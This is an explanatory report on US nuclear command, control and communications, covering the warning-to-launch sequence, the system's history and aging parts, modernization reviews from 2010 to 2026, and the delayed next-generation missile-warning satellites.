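# United States Nuclear Command, Control and Communications: Modernization and the Plans for Artificial Intelligence

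## What is nuclear command, control and communications?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures and equipment that lets the president of the United States make decisions about nuclear weapons and lets the armed forces carry out those decisions. Its equipment includes infrared satellites, early-warning radars, a war room in the Pentagon, converted airliners and ordinary telephone lines. The United States is partway through replacing much of this equipment.

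Officials use two overlapping terms. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the infrastructure that makes this possible. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, officials give the system a double job. It must ensure that forces can begin or end nuclear operations when the president orders it, and it must prevent accidents, theft and unauthorized use. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.)

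Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. Advisers may object, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. Officers have to obey only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

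### The five functions

The Department of Defense divides the work of NC3 into five functions. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, describes each one. The examples here are simple illustrations.

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. A satellite that registers the heat of a rocket motor does this, and so does an analyst who notices that several submarines have left port.
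- Planning: writing and revising options for the use of nuclear weapons. Staff might rework an option because a mobile missile unit has moved.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that precede an order, such as a conference call in which commanders tell the president what the sensors show.
- Force direction: putting into effect a decision to use nuclear weapons, to stop using them or to disable them. Sending a launch order belongs here, and so do the locks that stop a crew from firing without one.
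- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces, for instance getting a submarine to sea with a qualified crew and a working receiver.

### The parts of the system

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists NC3 sensors that include the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites in high orbits that watch for missile launches, and several families of large ground radars that track missiles in flight. Other sensors detect nuclear explosions and report their location, altitude and yield.

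People interpret this information and issue orders at command posts. The main one is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, runs another at its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, Nebraska. If an attack destroyed the fixed posts, aircraft would take over their work. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, is a flying command center for the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, serves as STRATCOM's airborne command post, a mission called Looking Glass. Its crew can launch land-based missiles. It also relays orders to submerged submarines under a Navy mission called "Take Charge and Move Out", or TACAMO.

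Secure telephone lines, undersea cables, radio relays and satellites connect the command posts to one another and to the forces that receive orders. Those forces are Minuteman III missiles in silos, Ohio-class submarines carrying Trident II missiles, and B-52 and B-2 bombers.

Nobody has published an exact count of the components. The Congressional Research Service gives "what some estimate as 250" systems, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives "more than 200". Cortino and Murphy write of over 250, but they cite the Congressional Research Service, so their figure isn't independent. The count depends heavily on what is treated as one system. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, counted 62 component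 systems in the Air Force's part, although the Air Force was responsible for most NC3 systems and paid for about 70 percent of them.

The auditors also found that most NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. For example, missile-warning radars overlap with missile defense, and the military's most heavily protected communications satellites carry ordinary operational traffic. An enemy who attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle would therefore also damage the nuclear system, intentionally or not.

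### From warning to order

Official documents set out the order of events that would follow a Russian launch of intercontinental missiles at the United States, but they give no minute-by-minute timetable. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) provides an unofficial one. Bruce Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer and a severe critic of US nuclear posture, and his times are best read as an informed reconstruction.

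In his account, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust about one minute after liftoff and pass the data to warning teams at STRATCOM, the Pentagon and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. The teams combine the sensor data with intelligence and call the sensor sites to check that the automated displays are right. By the fourth minute, they must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

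The next check is "dual phenomenology", the comparison of two independent sources that work on different physical principles. For example, an infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflections of its own radio waves. A fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other, so agreement between them is much better evidence than two readings from the same type of instrument. This check guards against false alarms, of which the United States had several during the Cold War. Blair reported that in the two most frightening cases, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three, and lost their jobs for it.

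The Department of Defense says that two sources "help clarify" the situation, but it does not say that both must report before the president is told. In Blair's timeline, the call to the president goes out between the fourth and ninth minutes, on medium or high confidence, and the radars pick up the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth. The second kind of evidence would arrive while the president was already weighing a response.

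Assessment is a human judgment about the warning data. The NORAD commander decides how valid the warning is for North America, and the STRATCOM commander does the same for other regions. Their assessments go to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call. A Pentagon officer, usually a one-star general but sometimes a colonel, then describes the response options and their expected consequences. Blair estimated about one minute for this briefing and about six for the president's decision. He added that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar estimate of under ten minutes, out of a total missile flight time of around 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes.

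The president does not have to answer within those minutes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, no rule requires a launch on warning, and US forces can withstand a first attack. Submarines at sea would survive, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. Blair did not dispute that the president can wait, but he complained that procedures, training and the fear of losing the command system all push a president toward launching before the first warheads land.

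An aide who is always close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. To order a strike, the president picks a plan and proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card, the "biscuit". These codes only identify him. According to Blair, the codes that make a launch order valid have always stayed with the military.

The Pentagon command center turns the decision into an emergency action message, the coded and authenticated order that directs nuclear forces to act. Blair described it as half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time, and codes to unlock the weapons and prove the order genuine. Sources differ on the role of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine on nuclear operations, the president directs the use of nuclear weapons through the chairman, but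 Blair held that the message passes through the chairman's organization without his personal involvement. As chairman, General Mark Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

The message goes to silos, submarines and bombers simultaneously, around 18 to 20 minutes after the Russian launch. Crews check its authentication codes against codes they already hold. Silo-based missiles could launch from about the 22nd minute, and the first Russian warheads would explode from about the 27th. US submarines would start firing from the 35th minute, and bombers would reach their firing points after eight to twelve hours. On these figures, the time pressure applies to the silos and the command system, since the submarines would fire after the first impacts anyway.

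### Always and never

The whole system is designed to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never work by accident or without proper authority. A writer for the online journal War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the tension between these requirements the "always/never dilemma."

It is a dilemma because a measure that serves one requirement often makes the other harder to meet. Missile and submarine crews, for example, need a code from outside before they can launch. This stops a rogue crew from launching, but it also stops a loyal crew whose commanders are dead or whose radio has failed. Planners can reduce that danger by giving the codes to more headquarters, but then more people could misuse them. Similarly, a prompt launch protects missiles from destruction in their silos but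 leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

Feaver and Geers examine the practice of "pre-delegation" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances if there was no time to reach him. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. Pre-delegation cost little, and it meant that killing the president would not disarm the country. But a commander who may act when all contact is lost must already hold everything that a valid order requires, so he could also give an unauthorized order that looks valid to everyone below him. Only his integrity then prevents unauthorized use, the "never" side of the problem. Pre-delegation also strains the unusually strict civilian control that Feaver and Geers add as a further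 requirement.

Accounts conflict on how the practice ended. Feaver and Geers mention a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of it, and say it is not publicly known whether any remains. Blair wrote that it lasted through the Reagan years and that President Bill Clinton rolled it back in about 1993. He said William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, had confirmed this to him.

John R. Harvey, a specialist in nuclear policy, says the system must assure both "positive and negative control" under the stress of a nuclear crisis. In military usage, positive control means that a proper order gets through and takes effect, and negative control means that nuclear weapons are not used without one.

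### Why one good link is not enough

Positive control is hard because an attacker would target the command system and nuclear explosions damage electronics far beyond the reach of blast and heat. A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The moving electrons generate an electromagnetic pulse, a very short and intense burst of radio energy. Wires, antennas and circuit boards pick up the pulse, and the voltage surge can make equipment malfunction temporarily or burn out its components. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that bursts above 100,000 feet can produce the effect over a wide area.

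Engineers shield and harden essential equipment against the pulse, but each link remains vulnerable to other threats, so the system needs routes that fail for different reasons. A second satellite of the same design would help if the first broke down, but not against a weapon that disables both. A satellite link needs a working satellite, a working terminal and a path through an upper atmosphere that nuclear explosions disturb. A buried cable needs none of these, but saboteurs can cut it and it cannot reach a submarine on patrol. Very low frequency radio carries short messages over great distances through nuclear interference, but it requires enormous antennas. Blair recalled that the Cold War Looking Glass aircraft trailed a wire three miles long, which tended to jam as it unwound.

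Movement is another defense, because an enemy cannot reliably target an aircraft without knowing where it is. According to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B* fact sheet of June 2024, at least one E-4B is on alert around the clock at one of many bases, and the Department of Defense describes it as ready to take off within minutes. Official sources do not support Cortino and Murphy's claim that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times. The claim may confuse ground alert with flight, or the E-4B with Looking Glass, which Blair remembered circling over the American heartland day and night during the Cold War. The difference between ground alert and flight matters because an aircraft on the ground survives only if its crew is warned in time.

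Estimates differ on how well this system would hold up. Blair judges that the command network would probably collapse within minutes, or at most hours, of a Russian first strike. Official estimates of disruption also vary. The Department of Defense expects some communications to fail for minutes to hours, while the Joint Chiefs allow for days, months or permanent loss. Outsiders have little evidence to test these claims against, because GAO's 2014 review of how NC3 terminals perform is classified.

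The Defense Department keeps two layers of nuclear command, control and communications. Leaders use the first every day and in a crisis. The second, called the "thin line", is a smaller set of survivable connections among the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and designated commanders. It must keep working through a nuclear war, and it must stay in service without interruption while the department replaces the equipment around it.

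## Why did the system grow old, and when was its replacement decided?

The United States military built its nuclear command system piece by piece from the 1950s, without an overall design, usually adding equipment because of a new Soviet weapon or a newly discovered weakness. It made its last large upgrade in the 1980s. After the Cold War, much of this equipment stayed in service while money and attention went elsewhere. The decision to replace the system has no single date. Officials took up the subject in 2010, and in 2018 they published a list of fixes for the entire system.

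### A system built in pieces

Cortino and Murphy begin their history in 1955, when the United States and Canada developed the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic that watched for Soviet bombers. An early computer network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, connected the warning system to the centers that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Construction of the line ended in 1957, the same year the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental missile, which the Arctic radars could not detect. The Air Force therefore built another set of radars for missiles, completed in 1961, and added the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program in the 1970s.

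Communications grew in the same way. Because an attack might leave national leaders unable to send an order, the Air Force developed a transmitter to broadcast launch codes from a long-range missile in flight. Different services and offices ran these programs, and the work of connecting them often came later.

Accidents and crises also prompted additions to the system. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow and hastened the fitting of electronic locks to nuclear weapons, according to *On the Precipice*, Hays's (2026) history and assessment of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip produced another. Both times US nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Surprise White House evacuation drills under President Jimmy Carter showed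 that the plans for getting leaders to safety were also weak.

William Perry, then an undersecretary of defense, called NC3 "perhaps the weakest link in our strategic forces today," according to Jeffrey Larsen's country profile of US NC3. Larsen dates the remark to 1970, but Perry took that office only in 1977, so it probably comes from the Carter years. In 1980 Carter signed a directive that called for flexible targeting and for command links that would keep working throughout a nuclear war.

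Ronald Reagan's administration paid for much of what this required. It added mobile command posts, launched Global Positioning System satellites and strengthened protection against electromagnetic pulse. Hays also lists the Ground Wave Emergency Network, a chain of radio stations, and Milstar, a protected satellite system, among the period's investments. The aim was to keep command working through a large nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

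### Neglect after the Cold War

The Soviet Union collapsed before some of this equipment had entered service. The United States sharply reduced its tactical nuclear deployments in 1991 and 1992. In 1992 it also created STRATCOM and dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had run the bombers and land-based missiles. Cortino and Murphy attribute the neglect that followed to the shift toward counterterrorism, aging infrastructure and uneven ownership of the systems.

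At a November 2024 event, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, described how the government's workforce had changed. He often asks audiences who has served in government for less than 25 years, and about 95 percent raise their hands. These people built their careers on fighting insurgents and terrorists, who did not threaten the country's existence or its satellites. *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, records his remarks.

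Ownership mattered because a program office has a reason to pay for its own aircraft or radio but little reason to pay for the connections between them. Kari Bingen, who interviewed Cotton, said that "no one likes to fund integration." Cotton recalled that it was also hard to persuade people to replace NC3 systems when they could answer that the systems worked now. He apologized for the failure 30 years earlier to plan a phased replacement of the missiles, submarines and bombers, and blamed both parties for it. As a result, the department now has to replace the weapons and the command system at the same time.

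### Floppy disks and old airliners

The best-known example of an aging component is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a data network that carries emergency action messages to nuclear forces. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) reported that SACCS ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and used 8-inch floppy disks. Its software was written in assembly language, a low-level code that typically runs only on the make of computer it was written for, so moving it to a modern machine would have meant rewriting it. Spare parts were obsolete and hard to find.

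The program began in 1963, and GAO listed the system as 53 years old. The hardware was newer, since IBM introduced the computer in 1976. GAO noted that a system may contain parts newer than its reported age.

SACCS had 175 users and cost $5.6 million in fiscal 2016. The department was starting a full replacement for $60 million, due in fiscal 2020. It could easily have afforded to replace SACCS sooner, which suggests that the system grew old because it was a low priority. Officials planned to swap the floppy disks for secure digital cards by the end of fiscal 2017. Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* that the change to solid-state storage came in June 2019, almost two years late.

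The aircraft are younger than SACCS but harder to replace. The Air Force received its first E-4B in 1980, and the Navy received its first E-6 in 1989 and later converted the fleet to the E-6B. Boeing no longer builds the airliners both are based on, so parts get harder to find each year.

Cotton compared maintaining such systems to maintaining a car from the 1960s. Owners of modern cars rarely have to think about the carburetor, while an old car needs frequent work by someone who knows it. He argued that the old weapons and command equipment still work because crews spend very long hours on them.

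### The reviews, from 2010 to 2026

Most new administrations publish a Nuclear Posture Review, which states what nuclear weapons are for and which ones the country needs. According to Hays, the 2010 review was the first that the Defense Department released to the public in full. The Obama administration used it to present reliable command and control as part of a credible deterrent, alongside warheads and delivery systems, and listed attacks on satellites and computer networks among the emerging risks. The review brought NC3 back into policy but did not commit the department to rebuilding the system.

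Personnel scandals prompted the next push. After mishandling nuclear weapons in the late 2000s, the Air Force set up a separate command for its nuclear forces in 2009. In 2014, after missile crews were caught cheating on proficiency tests, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an outside review of the whole nuclear enterprise. Both dealt mainly with leadership, morale and investment. A 2015 review covered NC3 itself, and the Defense Department spent years carrying out its recommendations.

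Cotton placed the turning point for the wider nuclear modernization in about 2016, when plans from around 2010 "came over the hump." In the defense authorization act for 2017, Congress then told the department to give the highest priority to modernizing the nuclear forces and "related command and control elements."

The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) has a section on modernizing NC3, in which officials called the system a legacy of the Cold War, "last comprehensively updated almost three decades ago." They set out a program of work:

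- protect NC3 satellites and computer networks against attack
- improve missile warning with more infrared satellites, better ground radars and data from missile defense sensors
- modernize the E-4B and E-6B missions and field new radio transmitters and terminals
- adopt new technology for displaying and analyzing information for the president
- help regional commanders plan nuclear and conventional operations together
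- produce a plan by May 1, 2018, to reform the way the department governs the system.

The last item led to a change of command later that year. The list contains few quantities or dates and no costs. It committed the department to fixing the entire system but left most of the design undecided.

The Biden administration's 2022 review continued this approach. Its five functions of NC3, which Hays reproduces, nearly match those of 2018. One difference is that nuclear planning became "adaptive" planning, meaning that staff should be able to revise options as a war develops. Officials also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for certain nuclear decisions. Cotton, who took command in December 2022, found the review useful mainly because it required him to check whether US forces still suited the threats. He said the existing plans reflected the world of 2010.

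In 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission on strategic posture called for urgent action and judged the approved modernization programs "necessary but not sufficient," according to Bingen's summary. Cotton agreed that the approved programs had to come first. He also wanted to be able to add or drop projects as conditions changed, since the plans would otherwise stay fixed for another 16 years.

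The second Trump administration included modernization in a broader document, the 2026 National Defense Strategy. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2026, Andrew Gebara, an Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, cited the strategy to support replacing the nuclear forces and the command system together. Gebara (2026) described this as one comprehensive effort, "from delivery platforms to the command, control, and communications" architecture.

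A separate nuclear review was still unpublished in August 2026, when Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) discussed what to expect from it. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, leads the review. He said that it covers guidance on the use of nuclear weapons and is not a broad review like that of 2022, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb, which relayed a *Washington Times* report. Its details are classified. Press accounts and Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) point to a larger role for tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia. Critics in Congress told *NBC News* that this could weaken deterrence, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax.

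A strategy of limited nuclear use would require more of NC3, although none of these accounts describes a new plan for it. The president would need to send precise orders to regional forces, learn what had happened, and perhaps stop using nuclear weapons while conventional fighting continued.

### The threats officials cite

Age alone could justify replacing old parts with new ones of the same kind, but officials cite changes in the threat to justify a different kind of system. When the Pentagon released the 2018 review, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan told reporters that the world had changed since 2010, according to SpaceNews.

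In the review, the Department of Defense warned that China and Russia in particular had developed means to "disrupt, disable, and destroy" US satellites. It concluded that NC3 satellites must become easier to defend and harder to knock out. Hays adds that Russia might place a nuclear weapon in low Earth orbit. In their best-known anti-satellite tests, China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 used missiles to destroy their own satellites in low orbits. The main US warning and protected communications satellites are about 36,000 kilometers up, so those tests don't show that a missile could reach them. Jamming and cyberattacks might still interrupt their service.

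In 2018, officials said that potential adversaries were putting considerable effort into weapons against networked systems. They said the department was working on network defense and on ways to confirm that data and messages are genuine, but they gave no example of an attack on NC3.

Limited nuclear war was another concern. The Reagan-era upgrade was meant mainly for a large nuclear exchange with one opponent, but by 2018 officials thought an enemy might use a few nuclear weapons to win a regional war. US leaders and regional commanders would then have to keep sharing information after the first explosions.

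The need to face two large rivals has become a more prominent argument for modernization as China has built up its arsenal. Hays describes China as becoming a "nuclear near peer" of Russia and the United States and notes that it never joined the arms control agreements that many analysts credit with steadying the Cold War rivalry. A command system used to watch two such opponents, and possibly to plan against both at once, must do more than one built around Moscow.

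Official language about China is less consistent than this suggests. *Nova Nacionalna odbrambena strategija SAD*, Mondo's Bosnian summary of the 2026 defense strategy, reports that the strategy does not list China as a threat. Yet Colby's nuclear review is meant partly to discourage China from assuming that the United States would hesitate to respond to nuclear use during an invasion of Taiwan.

### The case for old equipment

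Some in the Defense Department defended the old equipment. When GAO's findings on the floppy disks made news in 2016, New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported a Pentagon spokeswoman's reply that the system remained in use because "it still works." The Washington Times (2019) quoted Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron operated SACCS, as saying, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." He meant that an attacker cannot reach the computer over the internet because it has no address there.

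Isolation is an advantage, though a narrower one than Rossi's remark implies. An attacker could still bribe an insider or tamper with a spare part, and isolating SACCS doesn't protect satellites or radars. Still, Hays, who supports modernization, warns that changing from analog to digital equipment creates new weaknesses in cyberspace and in the radio spectrum. The floppy-disk replacement suggests a compromise, since technicians changed the part that was wearing out without connecting the system to the internet.

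Officials and reporters also seem to overstate the system's age sometimes. SpaceNews summarized the 2018 review as finding that many NC3 systems use technology "that has not been modernized in almost three decades." The review itself said that the system had not had a comprehensive update in that time, and the same section described newer satellites that were replacing the Defense Support Program and Milstar. It also judged that NC3 "remains assured and effective." Cotton called it "still a very robust system" in 2024, at an event supported by Lockheed Martin Space, which makes warning and communications satellites and has an interest in replacing them.

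These statements weaken any claim that the system is about to fail, but they do less to weaken the argument for starting its replacement early. Satellites and aircraft take many years to develop, so the department would be too late if it waited until the parts ran out. Even the new storage for SACCS, which was already underway in March 2016, took more than three years to arrive.

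## What is replacing the missile-warning satellites?

The Space Force is replacing its missile-warning satellites with a few large satellites in high orbits, under a program called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), and many smaller ones in low and medium orbits. The first large satellite was due to launch in 2023. In late October 2026 it was complete but still on the ground, and the Space Force had just moved it to a different rocket.

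### How a satellite detects a launch

Rocket exhaust contains very hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at certain infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so little of the ground's heat reaches space at those wavelengths. The Earth therefore looks dark to a sensor tuned to them, and a rocket shows up as a bright point once it has climbed above the thick air and cloud. That climb is why the first detection in Blair's timeline comes about a minute after liftoff.

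A single satellite measures only the direction of the bright point. To calculate the missile's position, ground software combines that measurement with one from a second satellite or assumes that the missile is following a typical climb. Repeated measurements over the next few minutes give the launch time and place and a rough heading. They also show how the brightness changes, which helps identify the type of missile because different types burn their stages for different lengths of time.

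The plume does not show whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional, because the missile burns the same way with either. It also gives only a vague idea of the target. A missile with a range of 10,000 km is moving at about 7.2 km per second when its engines stop. A simple ballistic calculation shows that a 1 percent error in measuring that speed shifts the predicted point of impact by more than 400 km. Early in the flight, crews may know that missiles are heading for North America without knowing which city or silo they would hit. Once the engines stop, the plume disappears and the warheads coast through space as much dimmer objects.

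Fires, gas flares and sunlight on high clouds can also produce bright points. In 1983 reflected sunlight probably caused a Soviet warning satellite to falsely report American missiles. Ground radars provide the second kind of evidence that dual phenomenology requires. The United States and Britain operate large warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England, and a newer radar in Alaska can help tell warheads from decoys. Radars measure distance and speed directly, but they cannot detect anything below the horizon. A missile 3,000 km away must be about 780 km up before a radar beam can reach it, so confirmation comes minutes after the infrared warning.

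### Three generations in high orbit

Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in 1970, spun about six times a minute, so each one's telescope swept the visible side of the Earth every ten seconds. This was enough for large Soviet missiles that burned for several minutes, but a short-range missile might appear in only a few sweeps.

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), built by Lockheed Martin, succeeded it. Each of its main satellites has one sensor that scans a wide area and another that can watch a chosen region much more often. The first reached orbit in 2011, the fifth on May 18, 2021 (Defense Daily, *U.S. Space Force Launches SBIRS GEO-5 Satellite*), and the last in August 2022 (OutRocket, *USSF-57*). According to the news site MeriTalk, the present fleet has six dedicated satellites, plus two infrared sensors that ride on classified satellites.

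The six satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth and so stays over roughly the same region. They cannot see beyond about 81 degrees of latitude, and they see the Arctic at a poor angle. The two hosted sensors fill this gap from elongated orbits, in which a satellite moves slowly when high over the north and passes quickly over the south.

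Next-Gen OPIR keeps this division, with two geosynchronous satellites and two polar ones. Lockheed Martin says the new sensors can detect missiles that burn faster and more dimly than older types, according to Airforce Technology's *Raytheon delivers second missile-warning sensor for NGG satellite*. Sensors have less time to observe a fast-burning missile, and a dim one is harder to separate from the background.

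GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, gives contractors and dates for the new programs. For three of them, it also gives the cost of software and its share of the total cost. The three totals below are calculated from those figures and are in fiscal 2025 dollars. For example, software for the geosynchronous satellites costs $318 million, or 5.33 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $6.0 billion.

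| Program | Contractors | Earlier plan for first launch | Latest date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, geosynchronous (2 satellites) | Lockheed Martin; sensors by RTX | 2023 | No firm date | $6.0 billion |
| Next-Gen OPIR, polar (2) | Northrop Grumman | 2028 | September 2028, if Congress funds it | $4.1 billion in two contract phases |
| Medium orbit, Epoch 1 (12) | Millennium Space Systems | September 2026 | May 2027 | $2.8 billion |
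| Low orbit, Tranche 1 tracking | Several companies | April 2025 | No earlier than May 2026 | $2.8 billion |

### The satellite that has not launched

Lockheed Martin won the first contract for the Next-Gen OPIR missile-warning satellites in August 2018, with a launch planned for 2023 (Insinna 2018, *Sprint toward new missile-warning satellites begins with first contract award to Lockheed*). By early 2024 the launch had slipped to 2025, and a late sensor from RTX threatened that date too (Albon 2024, *Missile warning payload delay could push back 2025 launch plans*). GAO had been predicting a delay of at least a year (Albon 2025, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*). The Space Force then moved the launch to March 2026 at the earliest. Program officials blamed development problems and a backlog of military launches (Breaking Defense 2025, *First Next-Gen OPIR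 missile warning launch pushed to 2026*).

Much of the development trouble was in software. Tests of the sensor's flight software found many anomalies, and the sensor contractor hired more testers and worked around the clock. GAO reports that the contractor overran its costs by about $340 million. Lockheed Martin completed the satellite in January 2026, four months late.

A problem with the rocket then delayed the satellite. It was scheduled to launch in May 2026 on United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Switches From ULA to SpaceX Rocket for Upcoming GPS Launch*. On February 12, the nozzle of a Vulcan booster failed during another military mission. That rocket still reached orbit, but officials suspended military flights on Vulcan. In July, GAO gave October as the earliest launch date for the warning satellite.

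On October 21, Lieutenant General Philip Garrant, the head of Space Systems Command, disclosed that six missions had moved from Vulcan to SpaceX. One was a next-generation missile-warning satellite, now assigned to a Falcon Heavy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026), which relayed reports from SpaceNews and SatNews. The satellite is almost certainly the first Next-Gen OPIR, because RTX (2026) delivered the sensor for the second only in April. OutRocket lists the launch for 2027 but still shows it on Vulcan, so the entry may be out of date.

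The switch away from Vulcan looks fortunate. Defense Daily's *ULA Launch Failure Sets Back U.S. Space Force's Launch Diversity Effort* reports that a Vulcan failed in November and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites, the first total loss in ULA's nearly 20 years. Manufacturing and software account for most of the delay between 2023 and January 2026, and the shortage of usable rockets has added at least nine months.

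In its reply to GAO, the program office blamed the latest delay on outside launch problems and said it was working within its "cost and schedule guardrails." That claim is hard to verify because GAO found signs of rising costs but no updated baseline to measure them against. GAO also found no spare time in the schedule for either satellite. Published cost totals differ too. Lockheed Martin's contract alone has grown to $8.2 billion, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*, well above the $6.0 billion that GAO's software figures imply. The SBIRS satellites still provide warning, but the delay means the oldest of them must last longer.

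### The polar satellites

The polar satellites will cover the shortest routes between Russia and the United States, which cross the Arctic. GAO reported in July 2026 that the program was on schedule, with launches planned for September 2028 and September 2030 and full capability in 2032. GAO warned that a late propulsion module could delay the first satellite. The program office replied that the module's main components had arrived on time and passed their tests. BAE Systems has delivered major parts of the first sensor, reusing hardware it developed for the geosynchronous satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems Completes Payload Component Delivery for Space Force NGP Program*.

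Even so, the Space Force wants to drop the polar satellites. It requested $1.5 billion for Next-Gen OPIR research and development in fiscal 2027 but nothing for them, arguing that the low- and medium-orbit satellites would cover the north. According to ExecutiveBiz, the House Armed Services Committee included $415 million for the polar satellites in its defense bill. The bill would authorize that spending but not provide the money.

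The Space Force's argument makes sense if the smaller satellites work and arrive on time. Ending the polar program would save money on satellites that the smaller ones might soon duplicate, but Arctic coverage would then depend on newer programs that are running late.

### Few satellites or many?

The main advantage of a high orbit is that each satellite has more of the Earth in view. From a height *h* above a planet of radius *R*, the share of the surface in view is *h* / [2(*R* + *h*)]. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 km, so the share is 42 percent for a geosynchronous satellite but only about 7 percent for one at 1,000 km. By area alone, three geosynchronous satellites could cover the Earth, although in practice they would miss the poles. At 1,000 km the minimum by area is 15, and a real network needs considerably more because the circular views have to overlap and the satellites keep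 moving.

The lower satellite is much closer to the missile, and signal strength falls with the square of distance. A plume directly below a sensor at 1,000 km therefore appears about 1,300 times as bright as it would from geosynchronous orbit. This lets smaller sensors detect dimmer objects, including gliders and missiles whose engines have stopped.

The table applies the formula to planned numbers of satellites. The medium and low altitudes are round figures for illustration. The averages count every satellite above the horizon, so they overstate what the sensors could usefully observe.

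| Orbit | Surface in view of one satellite | Satellites | Average number in view from a given place | Average after losing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geosynchronous, 35,800 km | 42% | 2 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Medium, 10,000 km | 31% | 12 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Low, 1,000 km | 7% | 72 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

If one of the two new high-orbit satellites failed, half the pair's coverage would disappear. The overall loss would be smaller for some years, while the pair works alongside SBIRS, but an enemy would still have only a few satellites to attack. In low orbit, the gap left by a single failure would move along with the orbit, and neighboring satellites would cover much of it. A satellite at 1,000 km circles the Earth in about 105 minutes and stays above the horizon of any one place for at most about 18 minutes.

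This comparison favors low orbits because it assumes that satellites fail one at a time. A faulty part could disable a whole batch of identical satellites, and a nuclear explosion in low orbit could damage many at once. The satellites that China destroyed in a 2007 test and Russia destroyed in a 2021 test were also in low orbits. Satellites in medium orbits are farther from such weapons, and fewer are needed than in low orbits, but their electronics are exposed to more natural radiation. The case for using several orbits together is that each has different weaknesses.

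### The medium-orbit satellites

The Space Force is buying the medium-orbit satellites in batches called Epochs. It originally divided Epoch 1 between Millennium Space Systems, a Boeing subsidiary, and RTX. It ended RTX's contract in June 2024 and later gave Millennium $386 million to build the other six satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *SSC picks Millennium to replace RTX for missile warning satellites* (2024).

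The first six satellites should now launch in May 2027, eight months later than planned a year earlier, and the other six in February 2028. Program officials told GAO that parts shortages, long waits for components and trouble fitting the pieces together had caused the delay. Assembled circuit boards were also late. The program rated the laser links between its satellites a medium risk, partly because of early test failures.

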